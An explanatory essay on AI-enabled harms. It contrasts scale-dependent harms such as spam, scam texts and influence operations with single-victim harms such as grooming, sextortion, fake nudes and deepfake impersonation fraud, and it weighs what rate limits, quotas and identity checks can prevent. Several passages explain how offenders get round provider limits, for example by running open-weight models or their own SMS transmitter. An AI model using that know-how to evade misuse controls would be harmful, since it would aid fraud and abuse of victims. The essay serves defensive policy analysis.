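# AI harms that need volume, harms that need one victim, and what throttling can prevent

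## What separates harms that need volume from harms that need one victim?

Artificial intelligence (AI) systems that write fluent text can help people send spam, run frauds, spread propaganda and manipulate individuals. The companies that run these systems can hinder them, and so can the messaging services, phone networks and banks that offenders also depend on. They can cap how much anyone does, check who holds an account, or review conversations as they happen. How much a cap achieves depends largely on how many people an offender has to reach to cause serious harm.

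Scam texting usually needs volume to do harm. Over three days in November 2024, a gang sent nearly a million scam texts while driving around Bangkok's Sukhumvit Road, TechSpot reported. They used an "SMS blaster", a device that imitates a mobile phone tower and can reach every phone within a certain radius. The texts warned people that their 9,268 points were about to expire and urged them to claim a gift. In a later Bangkok case that The Record covered, the texts linked to fake websites that stole banking logins and one-time passcodes. Most people who receive such a text presumably delete it, so if the gang had texted only one person, probably nobody would have lost anything.

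The other case is online grooming, in which an adult uses chat to draw a child into sexual activity, online or in person. In *A corpus-assisted discourse analysis of children's and groomers' talk in online grooming*, Evans and Lorenzo-Dus (2025) studied 75 chat logs that British police had shared with researchers. Each log records one adult talking to one child, and more than 80% of the children were girls aged 13 to 17. Grooming one child is a grave harm even if the adult never grooms another.

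Let H(N) be the total harm from contacting N people. For a scale-dependent harm, H(1) is negligible and the total becomes serious only when N is large. For a single-interaction harm, H(1) is already serious, because one exchange or one continuing relationship is enough to injure one person badly. Both totals may rise steadily with N (a groomer with five victims does roughly five times the harm of a groomer with one), so the classes are distinguished by the size of H(1) rather than by how fast the total grows.

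"Negligible" here means negligible per contact, not per victim. According to Quartz (2026), Americans who reported losing money in 2025 to an imposter scam, where the fraudster poses as a bank, a company or an official, lost a median of $700. As an illustration, if one recipient in 100,000 fell for a scam text and lost that amount, the expected loss per text would be 0.7 cents. A million texts would produce about ten victims, each with a real grievance, and $7,000 in total losses. Capping the campaign at 100 recipients would reduce the expected number of victims from ten to 0.001. The same cap would not protect a child whose attention a groomer already has, because the groomer needs to contact only that child.

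Crime statistics don't separate harms that need volume from harms that need one victim. The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC, 2026) counted $3.5 billion in reported losses to imposter scams in 2025. About four in five of the roughly one million people who complained had lost nothing, Quartz reported, while some had lost more than $1 million. In frauds that open with a fake security alert, the FTC found, losses are often limited only by how much money the victim has available. The same category therefore includes texts that briefly annoyed someone and frauds that took all the money a victim could access. The share of harmless contacts is surely higher than four in five, since few people report a text they ignored.

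### What an attack costs and what it does

An older division in computer security looks much like this one and is easy to confuse with it. Cormac Herley, in *Security, Cyber-crime and Scale*, sorts attacks by how the attacker's costs grow. Write C(N) for the cost of attacking N people. An attack is scalable when

C(2N) ≪ 2 · C(N),

meaning that doubling the number of people attacked adds very little to the bill. It is non-scalable when C(N) ∝ N, so that twice as many people cost twice as much.

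A hypothetical gang spends $5,000 on equipment and a hundredth of a cent on each text, so going from one million texts to two million raises its total cost only from $5,100 to $5,200. For a hypothetical fraudster who puts $20 of labour into researching each target, going from 1,000 targets to 2,000 doubles the cost from $20,000 to $40,000.

Herley's examples of scalable attacks are phishing (messages that trick people into giving up passwords), viruses, worms and web pages that infect a visitor's browser. Attacks that take work on each target are not scalable, which leaves scalable attacks a minority of attack types even though everyone encounters them daily. *Where Do All the Attacks Go? (2011)* gives the example that knowing a dog's name may open the occasional bank account, but finding out the names of a million people's dogs costs far more than the information is worth. Threatpost's *The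 Economics of Targeted Attacks* quotes Herley's advice to anyone running a scalable attack, which is to attack everyone as often as possible. The drawback is that an attack on millions of people gets noticed.

Herley also says that any cost that rises with each person attacked breaks the inequality, and mentions the old proposal to curb spam with a small charge per email. This is slightly too strong, because the charge has to be big enough to outweigh the fixed costs. The invented gang above already pays a hundredth of a cent per text and still scales easily. If each text cost ten cents more, a million texts would cost $105,100 and two million would cost $205,200, nearly double.

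Herley divides attacks by the attacker's costs, while the division between scale-dependent and single-interaction harm is based on the damage, so the two do not always match. For example, a propaganda outfit that pays people to write comments by hand is running a non-scalable attack, because its costs rise with every comment, but the harm is scale-dependent, because one comment does almost nothing. Herley's scheme does not cover grooming for sexual purposes, because he divides only attacks carried out for money.

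The Nigerian "419" scam, in which a stranger promises a fortune and then asks for fees, begins as scalable spam. Once somebody answers, it becomes what Herley describes as a non-scalable effort in manipulation. The spam itself is trivial to that person, but the manipulation may be ruinous, so the scam is a single-interaction harm that begins with a scalable search for victims. If software could carry on the whole conversation, the manipulation might become scalable too, with no less harm to each victim. This would also affect Herley's calculation of which targets are worth attacking, because that calculation depends on the cost of each attempt.

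Some groomers also search widely for a victim. Research described in SBS's *Inside the minds of online groomers* found a "scattergun" approach, in which offenders contact dozens if not hundreds of people online. A limit on new contacts could plausibly slow that search, but it would do little for a child a groomer has already found.

### Victims, messages and model calls

A "single interaction" usually involves one victim and many messages. The logs that Evans and Lorenzo-Dus studied contain about 112,000 words in total, or roughly 1,500 per conversation. The study counts words rather than messages, but assuming five to ten words per message, that is 150 to 300 messages for one child. The average is slightly high because the researchers excluded logs of fewer than 200 words.

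Kinzel (2021), in *The Language of Online Child Sexual Groomers*, studied a larger archive of 622 logs, in which the groomers alone wrote about 3.7 million words, or close to 6,000 per log. The "children" in these logs were adult volunteers collecting evidence, who had a reason to keep the offender talking, so real cases may well be shorter. Kinzel also found two approaches, one short and one long. Other accounts of how long grooming takes vary widely. *Parental Responses to Online Sexual Grooming Events Experienced by Their Teenage Children* describes a process that can last days, months or years, while the New Straits Times (2023) reported that WeProtect Global Alliance, a child-safety body, put the average on social gaming platforms at 45 minutes.

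When an AI model writes the messages, the number of requests to the model is also worth tracking, because it can be far smaller or far larger than the number of people contacted. A gang can ask a model for one good scam text and send it to a million phones. A fraudster who has a model draft every reply in a false romance may make 300 requests to deceive one person.

*Rate limits*, a page from the AI company Anthropic, lists the caps for customers who connect their own software to its models. On the "Start" tier, the cap for Claude Fable 5.2 is 4,000 requests a minute, though new customers may begin with less. The scam template takes one request. The entire false romance takes less than a tenth of one minute's allowance, spread over weeks. Only a campaign in which the model writes each text afresh comes near the limits. The same tier allows 100,000 tokens of output a minute (tokens are the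 word fragments that models read and write). At an assumed 50 tokens a text, that is 2,000 texts a minute, so a million would take a little over eight hours.

In all these cases, a person uses AI against somebody else. A chatbot can also harm its own user, for example by giving dangerous advice or encouraging them to hurt themselves. Because the victim holds the account, the provider has no offender to ban, and a cap on use restricts the person it protects. This kind of harm needs only one user and one conversation, so it belongs with the single-interaction harms, even though it may happen many times at a company with millions of users.

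### What can be limited, and by whom

Throttling means limiting how much or how fast someone can act, without judging the content of each act. A rate limit caps actions per unit of time, such as requests per minute. A quota caps the total in a period. Anthropic uses both. Under its quota, Start-tier customers who have spent $500 in a calendar month can't spend more until the next month begins, unless they get a higher limit.

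Jain, Hitzig and Mishkin (2023), in *Contextual Confidence and Generative AI*, describe rate limits as a way to make the flow of information slower or more expensive for users, and as a defence against high volumes from a single source. Solaiman (2023), in *The Gradient of Generative AI Release*, calls them a popular means of preventing attacks and harmful outputs. They also serve the everyday purpose of keeping servers from overloading. Jain and colleagues warn that badly set limits can hinder genuine communication and favour whoever has the most resources.

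A common way to enforce a rate limit is the token bucket, where a token is a permit to make one request, not a piece of text. For example, a bucket might hold at most 10 permits and gain one every second until it is full. Each request uses one permit, and a request fails if the bucket is empty. If the bucket is full and a program sends 15 requests at once, 10 go through and 5 fail. Four seconds later, four more can go through. In general, a bucket of capacity B that refills at r permits a second allows at most B + rt requests in t seconds. In this example, that is 70 in the first minute and 60 a minute from then on.

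Anthropic uses this method, so a customer's capacity refills continuously up to the maximum. If a counter instead reset at the start of each minute, a program limited to 60 requests a minute could send 60 in the last second of one minute and 60 more in the first second of the next.

Someone who types a message every 30 seconds never comes close to emptying the example bucket, whatever the messages contain.

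A limit can count other things besides requests. The table lists what each kind of organisation could cap, though practice varies between organisations.

| What the limit counts | AI provider | Messaging platform | Phone network | Bank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Requests or actions | Prompts per minute | Messages per hour | Texts or calls per hour | Transfers per day |
| Accounts | Accounts per customer | Accounts per phone number | SIM cards per person | Accounts per person |
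| Recipients | Usually unknown to it | New contacts per day | Numbers texted per day | New payees per day |
| Minutes | Time with a chatbot | A child's time on the app | Length of calls | Waiting time before a first payment |
| Money | Monthly spending | Charge per message | Charge per text | Amount per transfer |

Each of these organisations has only some of the relevant information. An AI provider can count requests, but it seldom learns how many people received the result. A bank may notice a large payment to a new payee but know nothing of the six weeks of chat that led to it. Offenders can also avoid a limit entirely. The Bangkok gang used its own phone tower, so a network's cap on texts per SIM card would not have applied. Offenders can avoid an AI provider's limits in the same way by using an open-weight model, which anyone can download and run without the developer's supervision.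 Limits on spending or requests are most likely to work where the offender has no substitute for the service. They work by making an account cost more than it earns, which is the idea behind a break-even quota.

A cap per account does little to limit somebody with a thousand accounts, so companies often combine it with an identity check, which is any test of who or what holds an account, such as a text-message code, a passport scan or an age estimate. Such checks have drawbacks. Jain and colleagues note that central identity schemes make surveillance possible, and that some people can speak about sensitive matters only if they stay anonymous.

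In per-session oversight, software or a person reviews what happens within a conversation and can interrupt it. Because this oversight judges content, it could in principle protect a single victim whom no cap would help. But Evans and Lorenzo-Dus warn that grooming can resemble ordinary talk between friends and that looking for tell-tale words is not enough. Offenders also move children into private or end-to-end encrypted channels. *Tools to combat online harms* (2025), from the British children's charity NSPCC, explains that only the sender and the recipient can read end-to-end encrypted messages.

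## How much volume do spam, mass scams and influence operations need?

The volume that spam, mass scams and influence operations need depends on how often a contact succeeds and how much each success is worth to the offender. The most thorough measurement for email spam dates from 2008. Spam has changed since then, but the same calculation applies to scam texts and, less exactly, to propaganda.

### Spam

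Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008), in *Spamalytics*, measured how often spam leads to a sale by tampering with campaigns that criminals were already running. The campaigns used Storm, a botnet (a network of infected computers controlled remotely). Storm's operators sent instructions through intermediary machines to the "worker" machines that sent the emails. The researchers ran eight of the intermediaries and edited the instructions so that links in the emails led to harmless copies of the spammers' websites. They could then count how many people visited and how many tried to buy.

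The largest campaign advertised an online pharmacy. The other two posed as greeting cards and April Fool's jokes and tried to get people to run a program that would infect their computers. The researchers replaced that program with a harmless one.

| | Pharmacy | Greeting card | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emails sent | 347.6 million | 83.7 million | 40.1 million |
| Reached a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
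| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or programs run | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Emails per purchase or program run | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

The pharmacy campaign therefore needed about 12.4 million emails per sale. That estimate rests on only 28 sales, so allowing for chance alone, the true figure could be anywhere from about 9 million to 19 million. Three-quarters of the emails never reached a mail server, and spam filters caught many of the rest. About one in 376 visitors to the pharmacy tried to buy something. Running a free program is a smaller step than paying, and about one in 12 visitors did so in the campaigns that offered one. This higher rate is the main reason those campaigns needed 50 to 70 times fewer emails per success.

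The 28 sales would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days, or a little under $8 per million emails. If the spammers had sent a tenth as many emails, they could have expected about three sales and $273. The researchers estimated that they had intercepted only about 1.5% of the botnet, and that the whole pharmacy operation might earn $3.5 million a year. The spammers probably kept about half of that, and the pharmacy got the rest. A tenfold cut in email volume would reduce the spammers' income from about $1.75 million a year to $175,000.

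Whether they would continue at that level depends on their fixed costs. Kanich and colleagues guessed that running the botnet cost about as much as employing two or three good programmers. If three programmers cost $60,000 each, for example, the cut would turn a yearly profit of nearly $1.6 million into a small loss. Spammers who paid someone else to send their emails had even less margin. The going rate was just under $80 per million emails, about 20 times what the spammers' share of the sales would have covered.

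If spammers had to cut their volume tenfold, they would probably lose less than nine-tenths of their revenue, because they could drop the least promising emails first. The pharmacy campaign sent its 347.6 million emails to only 213.8 million addresses, so many addresses got more than one. Response rates were highest in India, Pakistan and Bulgaria and lowest in the United States.

Kanich and colleagues warned strongly against applying their conversion rate to other campaigns, and response rates can differ widely between channels. *Spamalytics* recorded one visit to the pharmacy site for every 33,000 emails. In *An Empirical Study of Spam and Prevention Mechanisms in Online Video Chat* (2012), researchers ran their own spam bots on sites that pair strangers for video chats. Their pharmacy advert reached about 1.67 million people and drew 12,960 visitors, or one in 129. Dating adverts with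 a still image drew about one in eight. These figures count visits, not sales, but they suggest that a spammer on a poorly defended channel may need hundreds of times fewer contacts than one using email.

Text messages may be similar. *Short Message Service (SMS) Phishing Attacks and Defenses* (2026), a review of research on scam texts, describes a 2023 experiment in which Rahman and colleagues sent eight fake scam texts to each of 265 volunteers. About 17% responded to at least one, or at least one response for about every 50 texts. The real rate is surely lower, since volunteers are not typical recipients and not everyone who responds pays. According to *An Overview of 7726 User Reports* (2025), about one person in ten falls victim to a scam text, and Americans lost $470 million to such texts in 2024. Calculating a rate per message from either figure would require knowing how many texts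 people received.

Newer evidence on spam's costs and profits is also patchy. *Spams meet Cryptocurrencies* (2019) collects estimates from after *Spamalytics*, including a price of $100 to $500 per million emails and a yearly profit of $1.7 million to $4.2 million for the owners of another botnet, Cutwail. None of these sources tracks messages through to a sale, as Kanich and colleagues did. The 12.4 million figure is best read as applying to one heavily filtered product in 2008. A cap that would have ruined that campaign might be far too high to stop a scam text that one person in a few thousand falls for.

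### From first contact to payment

A spam email can lead straight to a checkout page, but many scams need a conversation first. OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, publishes reports on the scammers and propagandists it has banned. One report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025), divides a typical scam into the "ping" (a first contact), the "zing" (a message that stirs up excitement or panic) and the "sting" (taking money or valuable information).

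One operation, probably based in Cambodia, used ChatGPT to write texts that it sent in bulk to American phone numbers. The texts invited people to WhatsApp groups named after what sounded like a real investment firm. Anyone who joined saw half a dozen accounts discussing investments, one posing as an expert and the others as investors of varying experience. The scammers had written every part and translated the conversation from Chinese in one block. Eventually the "expert" would suggest that the newcomer invest too.

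In a mass text scam, only the first step, sending the texts, needs volume. If N people receive a text, a fraction r reply and a fraction s of those pay, the expected number of victims is N × r × s. Suppose a gang sends a million texts, one recipient in 1,000 replies and one replier in 20 pays. The gang would have 1,000 conversations and 50 victims. Cutting the number of texts tenfold would reduce the number of victims to five.

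This assumes that the gang can handle everyone who replies. If it has staff for only K conversations, the number of victims is s times the smaller of N × r and K. With staff for 200 conversations, the same gang would have ten victims, and most of its texts would be wasted. A fivefold cut in texts would then protect nobody, and a tenfold cut would only halve the number of victims. So a limit on first contacts reduces scams much more when gangs are short of targets than when they are short of staff.

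Scammers can also pay to reach people. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a scam called "Date Bait", which advertised a fake dating service on social media to Indonesian men interested in golf, yachts and fine dining. The adverts led to a chatbot posing as a flirtatious receptionist, which sent the men on to the messaging app Telegram. There, staff using ChatGPT pressed them to pay for a series of "tasks". The scammers' records suggest that they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and taking in thousands of dollars a day, though OpenAI could not confirm this. A cap on texts would not have affected Date Bait, because it first reached the men through social media adverts.

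### What limited the influence operations?

An influence operation tries to shift public opinion or political behaviour while hiding who is behind it. Like spam, it usually has to contact many people, and AI can write the messages for almost nothing. OpenAI's reports suggest that most of these operations lacked readers rather than text, so AI did not make them much more effective.

The clearest evidence comes from "Fish Food", a set of ChatGPT accounts linked to Rybar, a pro-Russian network on Telegram and X. The accounts wrote posts in several languages and batches of comments that appeared under the names of people with no declared connection to Rybar. In one case, a user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, each posted by a different account. Their views ranged from 57, for a tweet from an account with 827 followers, to over 150,000, for one from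 an account with more than 600,000 followers.

The same model wrote all six tweets in response to the same prompt, so this is close to a controlled comparison. Follower counts differ by a factor of more than 700 between the two extremes, and views by a factor of about 2,600. OpenAI concluded that follower counts probably mattered more than the use of AI. But six tweets is a very small sample, and each was worded differently.

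A second case involves far more posts. One ChatGPT user, whom OpenAI linked to Chinese law enforcement, asked the model to polish status reports on what the user called "cyber special operations". The reports described hundreds of staff, thousands of fake accounts and open-weight models running on the operators' own computers. According to one report, a single unit had made over 50,000 posts on more than 200 Western platforms, and fewer than 150 of those posts (less than 0.3%) had received more than 300 shares or comments.

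The same user had asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, now Japan's prime minister. The model refused, and the campaign apparently went ahead without it. OpenAI found YouTube videos with single-digit views, and the most-viewed meme it found on the art site Pixiv had 108. The user reported that platforms had removed almost 200 of the campaign's accounts within days. (The status reports also described dissidents who posted less or gave up after sustained harassment. That harm doesn't depend on reaching a wide audience.)

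An account's follower count doesn't fully explain how many views its videos get. "Stop News", a Russian operation in the October 2025 report, used ChatGPT to write scripts for short news videos and other companies' tools to make at least some of the footage. Its TikTok channel had about 1,900 followers and 56 videos, whose views ranged from 87 to 63,300. TikTok's recommendations, the topic or luck must have caused the difference. OpenAI found no sign that anyone had re-shared the videos or that the media had cited them.

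OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two sets of accounts that probably originated in China. The "Data Center Bandwagon" accounts made comments and images blaming data centres for higher electricity bills, and posted them with links to real news stories. The "Tech and Tariffs" accounts generated short comments in bulk, as well as cartoons about American trade policy. Most of the posts got little or no visible engagement. OpenAI put the activity in the lowest category of the Breakout Scale, which rates influence operations from 1 to 6 by how far they spread.

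Two operations did better by placing articles on real news websites, which already had audiences. "Trolling Stone" defended an alleged cult leader who had been arrested in Argentina, and "No Bell" criticised Western countries' role in Africa. Their Facebook pages did poorly. Some of the articles carried the name of an academic who does not seem to exist. Because of these articles, OpenAI rated both operations at the low end of Category 4, above Fish Food, which had a much larger following.

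This is decent but incomplete evidence that distribution was the bottleneck. OpenAI sees only the operations it catches, and those that hide best may also work best. OpenAI also has an interest in showing that people who misuse its products achieve little. Finally, views and shares don't measure whether anybody changed their mind.

According to *Large language models can consistently generate high-quality content for election disinformation operations*, Russia's Internet Research Agency employed 400 people around the 2016 US election and published almost 1,000 items a week at its peak. That is about 2.5 items per employee per week, and one person with a chatbot could now produce many times that. Yet the agency's posts reached an estimated 126 million Facebook users, far more than any of OpenAI's cases seem to have reached. Researchers still disagree about whether the operation changed anything.

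### More articles and more persuasive conversations

AI does raise output. In *Generative propaganda*, Wack, Ehrett and colleagues (2025) studied DC Weekly, a website with ties to Russia that posed as an American news outlet. Until September 2023 it mostly copied articles from other sites. It then began using OpenAI's GPT-3 to rewrite them. The researchers could tell because some articles included stray text from the model, such as a note that the article favoured Republicans and put Democrats in a negative light.

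After DC Weekly switched to AI, it published 2.4 times as many articles a day. The researchers used a busy earlier period as the baseline because the two months just before the switch were slow and would have exaggerated the increase. The site also covered a wider range of topics after the switch. Its budget, staff or something else may have changed at the same time, so AI may not be the only cause.

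Wack and colleagues tested whether quality suffered by showing 880 American adults articles about the war in Ukraine, drawn from ten published before the switch to AI and ten published after. Both sets made readers more likely to agree with the article's main point. The older articles were slightly more persuasive, but the difference was not statistically significant, and readers found the site about equally credible in both cases. So AI let the propagandists produce more articles with no clear loss of quality. The study did not measure how many people read them.

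Extra articles can help in other ways. Wack and colleagues think DC Weekly's routine news served mainly to make the site look real, so that its invented stories would seem credible. Repetition may also help directly. *The persuasive potential of AI-paraphrased information at scale* discusses the "illusory truth effect", in which people come to see a statement as truer after meeting it several times. But the effect works only on people who see the repeats, so it adds to the need for reach.

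AI can also hold conversations, which persuade better than articles. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) ran three experiments with 76,977 British adults, 19 AI models and 707 political issues. Participants rated their agreement with a political position from 0 to 100 before and after talking to a model that was trying to persuade them. The conversations lasted nine minutes on average and moved people by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The researchers estimated that the most persuasive combination of model and methods would move them by 15.9 points.

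Conversations with two of the models were 41% and 52% more persuasive than a 200-word message from the same model. A month later, 36% to 42% of the effect remained. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than one point. Prompting the models to use plenty of facts and evidence increased persuasion more, although the most persuasive models then made more false claims.

The experiments also suggest that persuaders don't need the best models. Hackenburg and colleagues took a small open-weight model and had a second model choose the most promising of at least 12 possible replies at each turn. This raised the small model's persuasive effect from about 6 points to about 9, about the same as a version of GPT-4o, a much larger OpenAI model.

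Other experiments have found similar effects on views of candidates. Nature Asia's *Artificial intelligence* (2025) summarises a study in which chatbots argued for one side before elections in the United States, Canada and Poland. The American part had 2,306 participants, and the effect was stronger among people who had opposed the chatbot's candidate. About a third of the initial shift remained weeks later, according to PsyPost's *AI can change political opinions by flooding voters*. Participants knew the AI would try to persuade them, and it's unclear whether the result would hold in a real campaign.

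### From one mind to an election

In all these experiments, the researchers supplied the audience. Hackenburg and colleagues paid people to take part and doubt that many would otherwise choose to have long political discussions with a chatbot. *A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) makes the same point by splitting persuasion into two steps. A voter must receive a message before they can accept it, and most studies of AI test only the second step.

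In the researchers' experiments with 10,417 people, chatbots were about as persuasive as real campaign adverts. The researchers then ran simulations that included the cost of reaching voters, and estimated that chatbots would cost $48 to $74 per persuaded voter, compared with $100 for ordinary campaigning. But they found that ordinary methods are much easier to expand, because there is no simple way to get millions of voters talking to a political chatbot.

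Invented numbers can illustrate how many people a campaign might need to reach to change an election result. Suppose a candidate is set to lose by 50,000 votes. Each voter who switches sides narrows the gap by two, so just over 25,000 switches would change the result. If one full conversation in 50 produces a switch that lasts until election day, the campaign needs about 1.25 million conversations. At nine minutes each, they would take nearly 190,000 hours of voters' time. If one person in 100 accepts the invitation to chat, the campaign would also have to send about 125 million invitations.

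The hard part of persuading 25,000 voters is getting 1.25 million people to talk, most of whom have no reason to. Money might not be an obstacle, since the total would be between $1.2 million and $1.9 million if the costs Chen and colleagues estimated held at that scale. Computing power is unlikely to be one either. In a local contest with a gap of 50 votes, the same assumptions give only about 1,250 conversations, which a determined group might well manage.

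Persuasion is also much easier to measure in an experiment than in an election. Researchers can assign people at random and compare the averages, and with enough participants they can detect tiny effects. Hackenburg and colleagues detected an average benefit from personalisation of only 0.43 points. In an election, nobody knows how each person would have voted without the operation. If 30 million people vote, 25,000 switched votes are less than 0.1% of the total, far too few for an opinion poll to detect. So the lack of proof that an operation swung an election is only weak evidence that it didn't.

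### One item that others spread

Sometimes a single story is enough for an influence operation to reach many people. DC Weekly helped spread more than a dozen invented stories, mostly about corruption in Ukraine. One accused Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelenskyy, of buying luxury yachts. Tens of thousands of people, including members of the US Congress, repeated it on social media, according to Wack and colleagues. Several of the other stories also spread widely. That is a far higher success rate than the Chinese unit's 150 posts out of 50,000, though the two counts measure different things.

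A fabricated recording could work in the same way, especially just before a vote, when there is little time to rebut it. But copying an existing fake may add little. The "Nine—emdash Line" operation, which probably came from China, used ChatGPT to write posts accusing the Philippine president, Ferdinand Marcos, of taking drugs, and shared them with a video that the Philippine government had already denounced as fake. OpenAI found that most of the operation's posts got little or no response, and that often the only replies came from the operation's own accounts.

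These exceptions still depend on scale. The yacht story would have done little damage if only one person had read it, and it became serious because thousands of others passed it on. But its creators did not need to post much, so a cap on their output would have made little difference. Limits on forwarding might slow such a story because they apply to the people who spread it.

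## How does harm arise from contact with a single person?

Someone who grooms a child, fakes a nude photo of a classmate or tricks a company's finance officer needs only one target, while spammers and propagandists need a large audience. A chatbot can also harm its own user with no offender involved. The damage may take a few minutes or several months.

### Grooming

The 45-minute average mentioned earlier for grooming on social gaming platforms comes from the online-safety firm Crisp. It analysed its customers' gaming data for WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2023*, timing conversations from first contact to the point where it considered them high-risk grooming. The shortest took 19 seconds, and the longest in its most recent data took 28 days.

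In a conversation of average length, the adult confirms that the other player is a child, builds trust and looks for vulnerabilities before bringing up sex. If the child responds, the adult soon tries to move the conversation to a private app, preferably an encrypted one. The longest conversations began with talk about the game, and Crisp thought a child in one of these conversations would probably believe they were in a romantic relationship.

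The 19-second conversation was seven messages long. Crisp considered it typical of offenders who contact many children at once and expect only a few to respond. This child ended the conversation, so a short time doesn't necessarily mean quick harm. Crisp measures the time until a conversation becomes dangerous, and that may happen long before any abuse.

The data also come only from gaming platforms that use Crisp. Month-long cases seem to be very rare there. If one conversation in 900 lasted 28 days, it would add about 45 minutes to the average. Grooming on other services may be slower, and a patient groomer who moves to another app early may never appear in the data.

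Assuming one message every 15 seconds, a 45-minute conversation would contain 180 messages, which is within the earlier estimate of 150 to 300 for the British police logs that Evans and Lorenzo-Dus studied. Both estimates are rough, but they suggest that a few hundred messages can be enough to cause harm.

WeProtect Global Alliance cites research estimating that between 9% and 19% of children experience online grooming. A separate project in 13 African and Asian countries asked about all kinds of online sexual exploitation and abuse in the past year. Its minimum estimates ranged from 1% of children in Vietnam to 20% in the Philippines. Some of the difference between countries may be real, but children in some countries may also be less willing to tell a researcher about abuse.

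Counts of reports are even harder to interpret. The National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which collects reports of child sexual exploitation from technology companies and the American public. According to the *2025 CyberTipline Report*, NCMEC received 1.4 million reports of "online enticement" in 2025, 158% more than in 2024. Enticement means communicating online with someone the offender believes to be a child in order to commit a sexual offence or an abduction. In more than 800 of the reports, the offender had travelled to meet a child.

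Reporting enticement was voluntary for companies until a US law passed in 2024 required it, so the rise doesn't show that grooming itself more than doubled. WeProtect Global Alliance's *Global Threat Assessment 2025* (2025) warns that reports often reflect companies' capacity and habits more than the amount of harm. Duplicate reports can make the total too high, while encryption hides cases that then go unreported.

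### Sexual extortion

Sexual extortion, or sextortion, means threatening to share a sexual image of someone unless they do what the offender wants. When the offender wants money, the extortion can happen very fast. NCMEC describes offenders who use fake social media accounts to persuade teenagers, mostly boys, to send a nude image, and then immediately demand payment.

Other offenders demand more sexual images, and every image the child sends gives them something new to threaten with. NCMEC (2026) warns that paying or cooperating rarely stops the blackmail. It also found that many offenders now move more quickly to private and encrypted apps.

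NCMEC received more than 80,000 reports of sextortion in 2025. About three in five involved sextortion for money, which accounted for more than 50,000 reports, up from more than 36,000 in 2024.

Thorn, an American nonprofit that builds child-protection technology, found a different pattern when it surveyed 1,200 Americans aged 13 to 20 in autumn 2024 for *Sexual Extortion & Young People* (2025). Only about one in five victims said the offender had wanted money. Offenders were more likely to demand further images from girls and money from boys.

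The two sources probably capture different cases. NCMEC gets most of its reports from companies, which may spot organised fraud more easily than threats from an ex-boyfriend. In Thorn's survey, 36% of victims knew the offender in person, often as a current or former partner or someone from school, and 61% knew the offender only online. About two in five victims said the offender was also under 18.

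Among respondents aged 13 to 17, 20% said someone had threatened them in this way. Only 6% of minors had said so in Thorn's 2023 survey, though that one included children as young as nine. Thorn thinks sextortion has become more common, but points out that the question came near the end of the 2023 survey, when participants may have been less engaged. An Australian survey that Thorn cites found a rate of 11% among adolescents. The true American figure is uncertain, but even 6% would be an average of more than one child per class of 20.

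Sextortion can cause severe harm even when the offender never shares the image. One in seven young people who had experienced it as minors said they had harmed themselves in response, according to Thorn's *New data reveals the devastating toll of sextortion on kids* (2025). NCMEC knows of at least three dozen American teenage boys who have taken their own lives after financial sextortion.

AI has changed this crime by removing the need to obtain a real image. NCMEC has seen cases in which a child refused to send a nude image, so the offender made one with AI and used it for blackmail. The Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a British charity that finds child sexual abuse images and works to remove them, describes similar cases in which girls were terrified that extortionists would send altered pictures of them to their parents or friends (IWF, 2026).

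The IWF also helps run Report Remove, a service for British children who want sexual images of themselves taken down. About 21% of the reports involved digitally altered images. That figure includes ordinary editing as well as AI, and not all of these children were victims of extortion.

There is much less evidence that groomers use AI to write their messages. WeProtect mentioned scripted grooming and extortion among the misuses of AI in 2023, but gave no figures. NCMEC's total of 1.5 million AI-related reports in 2025 is also weak evidence. More than 1.1 million of those came from Amazon, which had found possible abuse images in data for training AI. About 182,000 involved offenders who possessed, made or tried to make AI-generated abuse images. Groomers already write persuasive messages without AI, so it may matter less here than for images.

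### Fabricated sexual images

Making a sexual image of a real person can take a single ordinary photo and a few minutes. IWF found that some newer models need just one reference picture to produce a convincing result. The offender doesn't have to contact the victim, who often learns about the image only after somebody else has seen it.

Many of the offenders are children themselves. In a 2023 case in Spain, 20 girls aged 11 to 17 came forward as victims of "nudify" apps, which turn a photo of a clothed person into a fake nude. Eleven boys had helped make or circulate the images. In Romania, one high school student made fake nudes of 11 classmates. These cases had many victims but would have needed only a few dozen requests to an image generator.

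South Korea had the same problem on a much larger scale in 2024. Networks of Telegram users circulated thousands of images of people from more than 200 schools, universities and other institutions. More than 80% of the people police arrested were teenagers.

A fake nude can do serious damage even if only one person sees it, when that person is the victim's classmate or father. If the offender uses it for blackmail, nobody except the victim needs to see it. A wider audience makes the harm worse but isn't necessary for it. By contrast, a fake news story about a president does almost nothing if only one person reads it.

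Surveys suggest that it is fairly common for young people to be victims of sexual deepfakes, meaning realistic fake sexual images of real people. Of the 1,200 young people Thorn (2025) surveyed, one in 17 said they had been victims and one in eight said they personally knew a victim, according to FOX 13's *AI deepfake pornography targeting teens is rising, new survey warns*. One in 17 is only about 70 respondents, so that estimate is not very precise.

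According to IWF, a study of 11 countries by UNICEF, INTERPOL and the child-protection network ECPAT estimated that at least 1.2 million children had their pictures turned into sexual deepfakes in the past year. In some of the countries, this was one child in 25.

Investigators find far fewer images. IWF analysts confirmed 8,029 AI-generated images and videos showing realistic child sexual abuse in 2025, according to *AI-Generated Child Sexual Abuse* (2026). Videos rose from 13 in 2024 to 3,443 in 2025. Analysts classify an image as AI-generated only if its source or the file's metadata indicates this, so they probably miss some. They are also unlikely to see pictures that a few pupils share in a private chat, which are the pictures the surveys pick up.

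### Impersonating someone the victim trusts

In a targeted fraud, the offender picks a victim who can pay, pretends to be someone the victim trusts, and gives the victim a reason to pay quickly and tell nobody. The best-known AI case cost the engineering firm Arup about $25 million in early 2024.

According to Hong Kong police, an employee in the firm's Hong Kong office received a message that seemed to come from the chief financial officer in Britain and mentioned a secret transaction. The employee suspected a scam at first, but then joined a video call with fakes that looked and sounded like the chief financial officer and several colleagues. The employee made 15 transfers to five bank accounts and discovered the fraud after checking with head office.

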